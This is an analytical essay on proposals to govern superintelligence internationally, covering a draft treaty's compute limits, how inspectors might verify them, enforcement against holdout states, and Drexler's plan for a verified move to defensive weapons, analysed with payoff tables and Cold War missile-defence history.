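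The draft also allows autonomous agents. A military could, without any new training, put an existing model in charge of its drones and let it plan a campaign. A state could therefore obey every limit in the draft and still have the kind of agents that a services-based defence is meant to do without.

Scher and colleagues focus on training because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that if somebody trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research, governments will also have to control how people use it, which would require more invasive inspections. If coding agents have already begun to automate this research, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, the draft may need those inspections from the start.

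Scher and colleagues also consider and reject relying on defensive technology instead of a ban. They expect AI to make some attacks, perhaps biological ones, cheap and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have powerful AI before defenders have secured everything that matters. Drexler hopes to avoid this by finding and building the defences in advance. His approach seems more promising against hackers than against a new pathogen that needs a vaccine, because defenders can first try out hacking methods on their own systems.

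### Checking compliance

A government could cheat by secretly training a model in a declared data centre or by hiding a data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate problems.

In a declared data centre, inspectors could restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does, so slow cables would let a company run a model but not train a large one. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this relatively promising. But somebody might find a way to train with less communication than today's methods need. Inspectors could also measure power use, or rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match.

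Chips that report their own use would be less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing versions able to resist tampering by a government would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would need constant access to the buildings, or the operators would have to switch off the chips.

To find hidden data centres, governments could combine sales records, satellite images, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, in case one is a disguised data centre. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so sales records alone could miss many chips.

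According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the claim that states can detect a site with 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis, and researchers have not studied active concealment enough. A hidden site of that size could break the training limit in little more than a day. The paper assumes that each country's own enforcement works, so it does not cover how the United States and China would check on each other. It also does not cover how anyone would respond to a violation once it was detected.

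The draft lets members request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must give access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each could still spy on the other, which the draft encourages.

### A nuclear power that stays out

Suppose the United States and China have joined, but Russia has not, and it starts building a data centre for 100,000 H100s.

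Members would already be refusing to sell Russia AI chips or the equipment to make them, which could delay Russia considerably. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

If Russia smuggled in enough chips anyway, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice the building site. The Executive Council could ask for an explanation, but Russia would have no duty to admit inspectors. Members could then impose sanctions, freeze assets and refuse visas. They could also appeal to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

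The draft's last stage is "Protective Actions", which include hacking the project, seizing its chips and bombing the data centre. Any member could act without a prior vote if it had credible evidence that Russia was developing superintelligence or was about to. It would not have to prove what Russia intended, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The attacker would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change the government. Afterwards the Executive Council would review whether the action had been necessary and proportionate. No member would have a duty to attack, so each might wait for another to take the risk.

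Nuclear retaliation becomes a danger by this stage, but Scher and colleagues do not discuss it. The draft forbids reprisals for a proper Protective Action, but that rule binds only members. The precedents Scher and colleagues give for using force are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea.

A footnote in the draft treats a superintelligence built by any non-member as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, which suggests how members might justify the risk of striking a non-member's data centre. Let *q* be the chance that the data centre causes such a disaster, *k* the fraction of that risk that a strike would remove, and *r* the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war. If the two disasters are equally bad, the strike makes sense only if *kq* > *r*. A government that puts *q* at 10 per cent and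 expects a strike to remove half the danger should strike only if it puts the risk of starting a nuclear war below 5 per cent. If it puts *q* at 1 per cent, the limit is 0.5 per cent.

Russia would know roughly how worried the other governments were. It might well conclude that they would not attack, in which case the threat would not deter it. Critics find the same weakness in MAIM.

The coalition would also have little time. Once the data centre was running, it would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about three hours, and a run 100 times larger would take less than 12 days. Members would probably have to decide during construction, when Russia could still plausibly say that the building was for ordinary business.

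Waiting would also weaken the coalition, because its members would have frozen their own AI research. If Russian algorithms kept improving threefold each year, Russia could get 27 times as much out of each chip after three years. The coalition would still have far more chips, but could not use them to keep up without breaking its own treaty.

If the United States or China refused to join, there would be no treaty to enforce. If either joined and later wanted to leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A government leaving to race for superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep them. Scher and colleagues mention that the two powers could install kill switches in each other's data centres. That would give each a strong reason to stay, but it would also let either one turn off the other's AI services at the start of a war.

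### A company that breaks the limit

Suppose Brazil is a member and a Brazilian company secretly assembles 1,000 H100s. The Brazilian government acts first because the treaty obliges it to prevent such projects. It can use ordinary policing, such as going through sales records, having undercover officers offer chips for sale, and protecting employees who report the company. When the police find the cluster, they can seize it and prosecute the owners.

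A group with fewer chips would be harder to find, but its training would take longer. With 100 H100s it would need about four months to break the limit, during which investigators could find the group or a member could change their mind.

If Brazil protected the company, the Executive Council could call for sanctions or recommend a Protective Action. Brazil has no nuclear weapons, so members would risk less by carrying it out. If the company moved to Russia with the Russian government's approval, members would face the same choice as with the state data centre. Policing companies therefore depends on nearly every country joining, or at least on no nuclear power sheltering them.

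The draft applies the same limits to Russia and the company, but only the company is subject to a government that can safely enforce them. A nuclear power might be exempt in practice because nobody dared to attack it.

### What militaries would give up

The draft has to answer the objection from Hendrycks and colleagues that militaries want the abilities a moratorium would stop. They add that without verification, each power would fear that its rivals were working in secret and would continue its own work, and that without the threat of force, states would break their promises. Scher and colleagues include both verification and force, so their draft answers this objection much better than a voluntary pause does, though it still needs governments to want it.

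They answer that leaders will want it once they understand that a superintelligence could kill everyone, including its builders. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that fear will work this way. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

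Both predictions could be right in different circumstances. A leader can refuse the gamble without fear of falling behind only if confident that rivals have stopped. Suspicion of a hidden data centre would undermine that confidence, so gaps in verification are more serious here than in a treaty with lower stakes.

Militaries would also give up less than the objection suggests. They could keep using existing models to hack and to control drones, and would mainly lose future improvements. Under the draft, sensitive sites such as military data centres would have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This should make the treaty easier for generals to accept, but a government with a secret programme would probably put it at one of these sites.

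### Positions at the end of 2026

The American government is far from supporting a ban. On 19 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that President Trump had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Rendall and colleagues quote a simpler view from September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The two leading powers have taken one small step that Scher and colleagues recommend. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which resembles the hotlines on MIRI's list of immediate steps.

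Some developers now want limits too. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards under American leadership. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

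OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, an idea that its chief scientist had put forward a week earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* positions

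perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity comes closer to measuring ability than a count of operations does, and it would reflect progress from better algorithms. But an inspector can't measure it without access to the model, whereas satellites can at least detect a large data centre. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish an AI service from an autonomous agent, because the same model can power either.

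Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. The proposal sets no penalty even for companies, so it gives nobody leverage over a state that declines. Altman and Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which is a good reason to expect some to decline.

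## Drexler's later proposal for verified defence between great powers

Drexler's 2019 plan set aside the question of how powerful rivals could build strong defences without provoking one another. He took it up between 2024 and 2026 in essays published as *AI Prospects*. Under his proposal, governments would go on competing for now, and wouldn't have to stop developing AI or give up autonomous agents. Once AI could design and manufacture almost anything quickly, they would switch together to building defensive weapons in enormous numbers, and each would check that the others' weapons were defensive.

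The goal is defensive stability, a state of affairs in which each side can block attack and none can gain by striking first.

### The late pivot

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler calls the switch a pivot and places it "late in the game, but before a crisis". He thinks asking governments to reverse course today would be unrealistic, and that what they need now is a plan they could adopt quickly.

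Drexler sketches how this might happen. Analysts first study how AI could make large-scale defence possible, and experts from rival countries discuss it unofficially. Governments then look for an alternative to the race because they are increasingly uncertain about it, and the plans are ready. They set up inspections and rapidly replace offensive forces with defensive ones. The great powers remain independent and still have disputes, but these no longer threaten their existence. Drexler suggests the change of weapons might take years rather than decades, or possibly only months.

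Leaders don't have to endorse any of this in advance. Drexler points out in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that some analysts can prepare for a pivot while official policy remains competitive. Generals and arms manufacturers would also have less reason to resist than under ordinary disarmament, because they would design and build the new defences, partly with skills and factories developed for the race.

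In the 2019 plan, one group of defenders prepared while a nuclear-armed rival watched. The pivot avoids this serious weakness by having the rival prepare too, but its timing is delicate. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that no government can be confident of winning, because it can't predict the next advance in AI, how new weapons will perform in a war, or what its rival has already stolen. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023.

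Drexler hopes this uncertainty will make governments cautious. If the uncertainty disappeared, a side that saw it was losing might attack while it still could. He suggests it might use a nuclear electromagnetic pulse against its rival's data centres, gambling that the rival would respond in kind instead of destroying cities.

The pivot therefore has to come after AI can mass-produce defences and before either side thinks it has won. That period might last for years, but if AI research accelerated suddenly, it might be too short to use.

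### What has to come first

Drexler expects the necessary abilities to arrive in roughly this order, mainly because the later ones depend on the earlier ones:

1. **Provably secure software.** AI is improving quickly at both writing code and proving theorems.
2. **Structured transparency.** Rivals need trustworthy software before they can share secrets safely.
3. **Enormous manufacturing capacity.** Factories are harder to develop than software or sensors.
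4. **New systems designed, deployed and adapted on a large scale.** This requires the factories.
5. **Overwhelming numbers of verifiably defensive weapons.** This requires everything else.

Faster progress could compress the sequence, he argues, without changing the order.

Starting inspections before mass production would help a great deal, because governments could practise them while the stakes were lower. The order of the last three steps is less reassuring, because a factory that can make a million interceptors can probably make a million attack drones, and it would exist before the defences did. Inspectors would have to be in the factories from the beginning.

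### Structured transparency

Structured transparency means arrangements that reveal agreed facts, such as compliance with a limit, while keeping other secrets. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on the subject that Drexler helped to write, traces many disputes over sharing information to "the copy problem", which is that once somebody has a copy, the sender can't control what they do with it. For example, an inspector who reads the code of an air-defence system to make sure it can't attack cities may also learn how to fly past it.

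In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler lists six tools for controlling the flow of information. He explains them mostly with civilian examples, such as banks looking for fraud. The military uses below are illustrations.

| Tool | What it does | Possible use between rival militaries |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes identifying details | Report how many interceptors a region has, but not where each one is |
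| Rate control | Limits the number of questions | Allow 20 checks a year, too few to map a whole force |
| Query filtering | Permits only certain questions | Ask whether a missile can fly more than 100 km, but not how it finds its target |
| Time windows | Limits when information is available | Reveal a submarine's patrol area a year later |
| Pattern discovery | Lets AI search secret data and report only agreed findings | Search factory records for missing rocket motors |
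| Revocable permissions | Lets overseers widen or withdraw access | Open a suspicious site if officials from both countries enter their keys |

The continuous surveillance in the 2019 plan could have exposed the submarines that nuclear powers rely on for retaliation. Time windows might ease this problem. Knowing where a submarine patrolled a year earlier would be little use for a surprise attack, although a rival might learn something from several years of such records. Drexler now writes that uncertainty is sometimes stabilising and that governments can choose what to keep hidden.

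The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limited arrangements of this kind. They agreed to surveillance flights with restricted cameras over military facilities, admitted inspectors to missile sites, and left their silos visible to satellites. These methods worked for large objects that stay in one place. Software is much harder to verify, as the difficulty of inspecting drones shows.

The prospects for verification in data centres are fairly good. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, each data centre would contain special checking devices, and another data centre, verified by both sides, would analyse secret data without revealing it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* includes a more intrusive version,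 in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside a guarded site with the researchers and their computers. Only the researchers, finished models bound for other data centres, and reports approved by both sides could leave.

Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complex, could fail and would need both sides' trust. A single bug might expose a secret or conceal a violation. He expects trust to grow gradually, as imperfect checks help governments build better ones.

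### The payoffs of cooperating and racing

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler uses a table to set out the choice facing two great powers. Each cell gives one state's payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival seeks defensive stability | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **State seeks defensive stability** | 95, 95 | −100, +100 |
| **State seeks domination** | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

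The uncertain entries represent a race that either side might win.

Dominating the world is worth only 5 points more than sharing it because, Drexler argues, AI could make everyone so rich that a larger share would hardly matter. Suppose a state has half of today's resources and the total grows a thousandfold. The state becomes 1,000 times richer if it keeps its half and 1,800 times richer if it takes 90 per cent. Drexler assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling is worth the same. The logarithms of 1,000 and 1,800 are about 6.9 and 7.5, so sharing provides 92 per cent of the satisfaction of taking nearly everything.

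Drexler thinks well-informed, rational governments that had confidence in each other would choose joint defence. He thinks real governments race largely because they have never seriously considered joint defence possible.

Another possible reason follows from his own numbers. If each side has an even chance of winning the race for domination, the ±100 payoff averages 0. If its rival cooperates, a state gets 100 by racing and 95 by cooperating. If its rival races, it gets 0 by racing and −100 by cooperating. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, but if both race, each gets 0 instead of the 95 it would get if both cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and convincing both governments that joint defence is feasible would not resolve it.

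Inspections could. Suppose they catch a cheat with probability *q*, and that both states then return to a race worth 0. Suppose also that the rival cheats with probability *r*. A state that cooperates gets 95 if the rival is honest and loses 100 if the rival cheats undetected, so it can expect

95(1 − *r*) − 100*r*(1 − *q*).

A state that cheats gets 100 if the rival is honest and the inspectors miss the violation. If both cheat, they are in a race anyway. The cheat can expect

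100(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

The first amount is larger when

95(1 − *r*) > 100(1 − *q*).

| Chance of catching a cheat (*q*) | Cooperating pays if the rival's chance of cheating (*r*) is below |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | Never pays |
| 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 74% |
| 90% | 89% |

This is an illustration, since nobody can measure what dominating the world is worth. But it shows why inspections can be useful even when they are far from perfect. They make cheating less attractive and protect an honest state from some of the harm.

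The result depends heavily on the 5-point gap. Drexler admits that his figures may undervalue the satisfaction of defeating an enemy or recovering "sacred national soil". If domination were worth 200, inspectors would have to catch more than 52 per cent of violations even if each state were certain that the other was honest. The calculation also assumes that inspectors catch a cheating state before it has gained a lead. A state that had cheated for three years might start the new race well ahead.

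Even with good inspections, a government that is sure its rival will cheat should race unless *q* is 100 per cent. Each state would prefer to cooperate if the other did, but each may wait for the other to start.

### Warnings and threats

Drexler proposes getting a reluctant rival to begin through "coercive cooperation", which means pressuring it to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides. The rival might be reluctant because it doesn't realise that defence is feasible, because its military has always planned to win, or because it expects the other side to exploit any concession.

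Drexler draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats to describe the kind of pressure he has in mind. A state that warns a rival is saying what it would have reason to do anyway. Drexler's example is "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves", which nobody doubts. A threat commits a state to a punishment it might not want to carry out. If a government promises a nuclear strike in response to an attack on an ally, its enemies may wonder whether it would risk its own cities.

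A state seeking the pivot could warn its rival that an uncontrolled race might destroy them both, but that it would have to keep arming if the rival refused to cooperate. This warning is easier to believe than MAIM's threat to sabotage a nuclear power's data centres, because the state is already arming.

Drexler writes that a government signals that it may have hostile intentions if it rejects mutual security while understanding that it is feasible. But the government might instead distrust the inspections, or the AI-written analysis that its main enemy keeps recommending. Drexler wants the analysis to be public so that anyone can check it, which would help. Even so, if one side took a refusal as a sign of hostility and started arming faster, the other would probably conclude that the first side was hostile.

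### A prisoner's dilemma or a dilemma of trust

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states racing to superintelligence are not in a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Racing would then risk preventive war and loss of control, as Rendall and colleagues describe. Even if the winner kept control of its AI, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's democracy.

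For these reasons Katzke and Futerman give a lone winner a very low payoff. In their table, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to do whatever the other does. With these payoffs, even if there are no inspections, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 89 per cent likely to race. With Drexler's numbers, a state about that suspicious of its rival should hold back only if inspectors catch nine cheats in ten.

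A small risk of losing control of AI is enough to turn Drexler's table into a trust dilemma. Suppose the winner has a probability *x* of losing control of its AI, which would be as bad for it as being dominated. Winning is then worth 100 − 200*x*, which is less than 95 if *x* is above 2.5 per cent. Anyone who takes loss of control seriously should therefore agree with Katzke and Futerman that the game is a trust dilemma.

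If *x* is 10 per cent, winning is worth 80 and an even race is worth −10 on average. Without inspections, cooperation is then the better choice only if the rival's chance of racing is below about 14 per cent. Inspections that caught half of all cheats would raise that threshold to 57 per cent. The two tables require such different levels of trust because a state that holds back alone does 100 points worse than in a race in Drexler's table, but only 1 point worse in Katzke and Futerman's.

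A race could still happen, as in Katzke and Futerman's own example. If the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20 per cent chance of facing a Chinese one if it holds back, a government concerned only with national survival will build its own.

They are also much more pessimistic about controlling military AI in general, because military and civilian uses of AI look alike and both will spread throughout society. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because monitoring close enough to prove compliance can also make a state less safe. A project to build superintelligence might be separate enough from everything else to be monitored without this risk. But Drexler's inspectors would have to examine the armed forces themselves, so his proposal depends much more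 on structured transparency working well.

### Telling shields from swords

Drexler's case for defensive stability rests partly on *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). Jervis argues that the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
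|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible policies |
| **Forces look different** | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but aggression may succeed | Doubly stable |

Drexler believes AI could move the world from the most dangerous combination to the safest. Inspections would let governments tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and AI-designed defences would protect countries without threatening their neighbours.

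Jervis concedes that few weapons are purely defensive, and suggests looking at whether a weapon can enter enemy territory. A short-range interceptor fixed to a concrete base can't, and an inspector could confirm this by examining its fuel tank and mountings. Mobile defences are more ambiguous because they can protect an advancing army. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. Cyberdefence is even more ambiguous, because a service that finds flaws in its owner's software can find the same flaws in everyone else's.

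Physical limits on weapons are valuable in a world with holdout states because they work whatever software controls the weapons. If a military's weapons can't reach another country, an autonomous agent commanding them can't invade it, so inspectors would not have to prove that no such agent existed. Countries would still need other protection against an agent that could break into foreign computers or help to make a pathogen.

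### Half-built shields

Missile defence is the hardest case for Drexler's use of Jervis. Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power able to protect its cities could attack with much less fear of retaliation. Jervis therefore counts a shield for cities as offensive, though a shield for missile silos may be defensive because it preserves the ability to retaliate.

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, President Reagan (1983) acknowledged that others might see defences as aggressive if the United States combined them with offensive weapons. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, did see the plan that way, calling it "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union", according to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*. Simon Ramo, who had helped to develop the ballistic missile, wondered why anyone would use a missile-defence weapon only against missiles if it could also hit targets on the ground.

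A weak shield can alarm a rival because it does little to protect a country from a full attack but greatly improves its chances in a surprise attack of its own. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 90. If its rival attacks with everything it has, 910 warheads get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, only 100 are left to retaliate, and the shield stops all but ten.

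David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, told reporters that defences on both sides would be stabilising. That may be true of complete shields. In the example, if the second country had the same half-built shield, both countries would have a reason to strike first.

During a transition to defence, each country wants its own shield to work and the other's to fail. Americans who supported Reagan's shield also worried about a Soviet one. The Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* warned that the Soviet Union might strike first and rely on its defences to limit the damage from retaliation. It called for American missiles that could get through those defences. In the 1960s, American planners had likewise responded to defences around Moscow by preparing to put several warheads on each missile.

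In 1985, Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze proposed something very like a late pivot. The superpowers would make deep cuts in nuclear weapons for ten years, then move cooperatively to non-nuclear defences, which might take decades, and perhaps eventually abolish nuclear weapons. As Michael Krepon recounts in *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Nitze said the United States would deploy defences only if they were feasible, could survive an attack, and cost less to expand than the missiles needed to overcome them. Reagan's shield could not meet these conditions. Nitze's effort still helped bring about the arms-control agreements of the next few years, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a book about him.

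The order of the steps matters. If both countries first moved their warheads to submarines that the other couldn't find, a first strike might destroy only 100 of the 1,000. A shield that stopped 90 would still let 810 through, so attacking would make no sense. *Strategic defenses and the transition to assured survival*, an interim technical report on Reagan's plan, also found that the superpowers could avoid a period with a great incentive to strike first if the defences were highly survivable. Drexler wants a much faster transition than Nitze did. That would shorten the dangerous period but leave less time to discover that one country was installing its shield ahead of schedule.

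The argument has returned with Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States now proposes to build. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) object to it on grounds similar to Andropov's. Three weeks earlier, they argued in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that it would not work at an affordable cost. The two objections are compatible because a rival has to plan for the possibility that the shield works better than expected.

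### Drexler's reply about scale

Drexler argues that with AI-run factories and verified limits on offensive weapons, a state could have far more defences than its rivals had weapons to attack them. This is his reply to critics of missile defence who object that an extra missile is cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop it. He says their comparison assumes both sides build on a similar scale. If stopping one unit of attack takes *c* units of defence, a state with *D* units of defence can stop *A* units of attack whenever *D* > *cA*. Even if *c* is 4, a state with 100 times as much defence as its rival has offence can stop everything its rival launches.

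This is a good reply as long as everyone keeps to the limits. It also answers Nitze's third condition, which mattered because the Soviet Union was free to build more missiles. But a holdout state has factories too. Suppose two states have equal factories, and one has built up 36 months' worth of defences when the other breaks the agreement and makes only offensive weapons. If *c* is 4, after *t* months the defender needs 4*t* units and has 36 + *t*, so the attacker catches up after 12 months.

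The stockpile therefore gives the honest state a year to notice the violation and respond, for example by making its own offensive weapons. That is an improvement on today, when a surprise attack could take minutes. A bigger stockpile or cheaper interceptors would give the honest state more time.

A state that refused the agreement from the start would be much harder to deal with. It would admit no inspectors and accept no limit on *A*, so its rivals couldn't know how much defence was enough. If they built a huge shield anyway while keeping their own nuclear weapons, the holdout would have the same reason for alarm that Andropov had. The rivals could offer it inspections of their own forces and a share of the new wealth, but if it still refused, they would have to keep deterring it while they built their defences.
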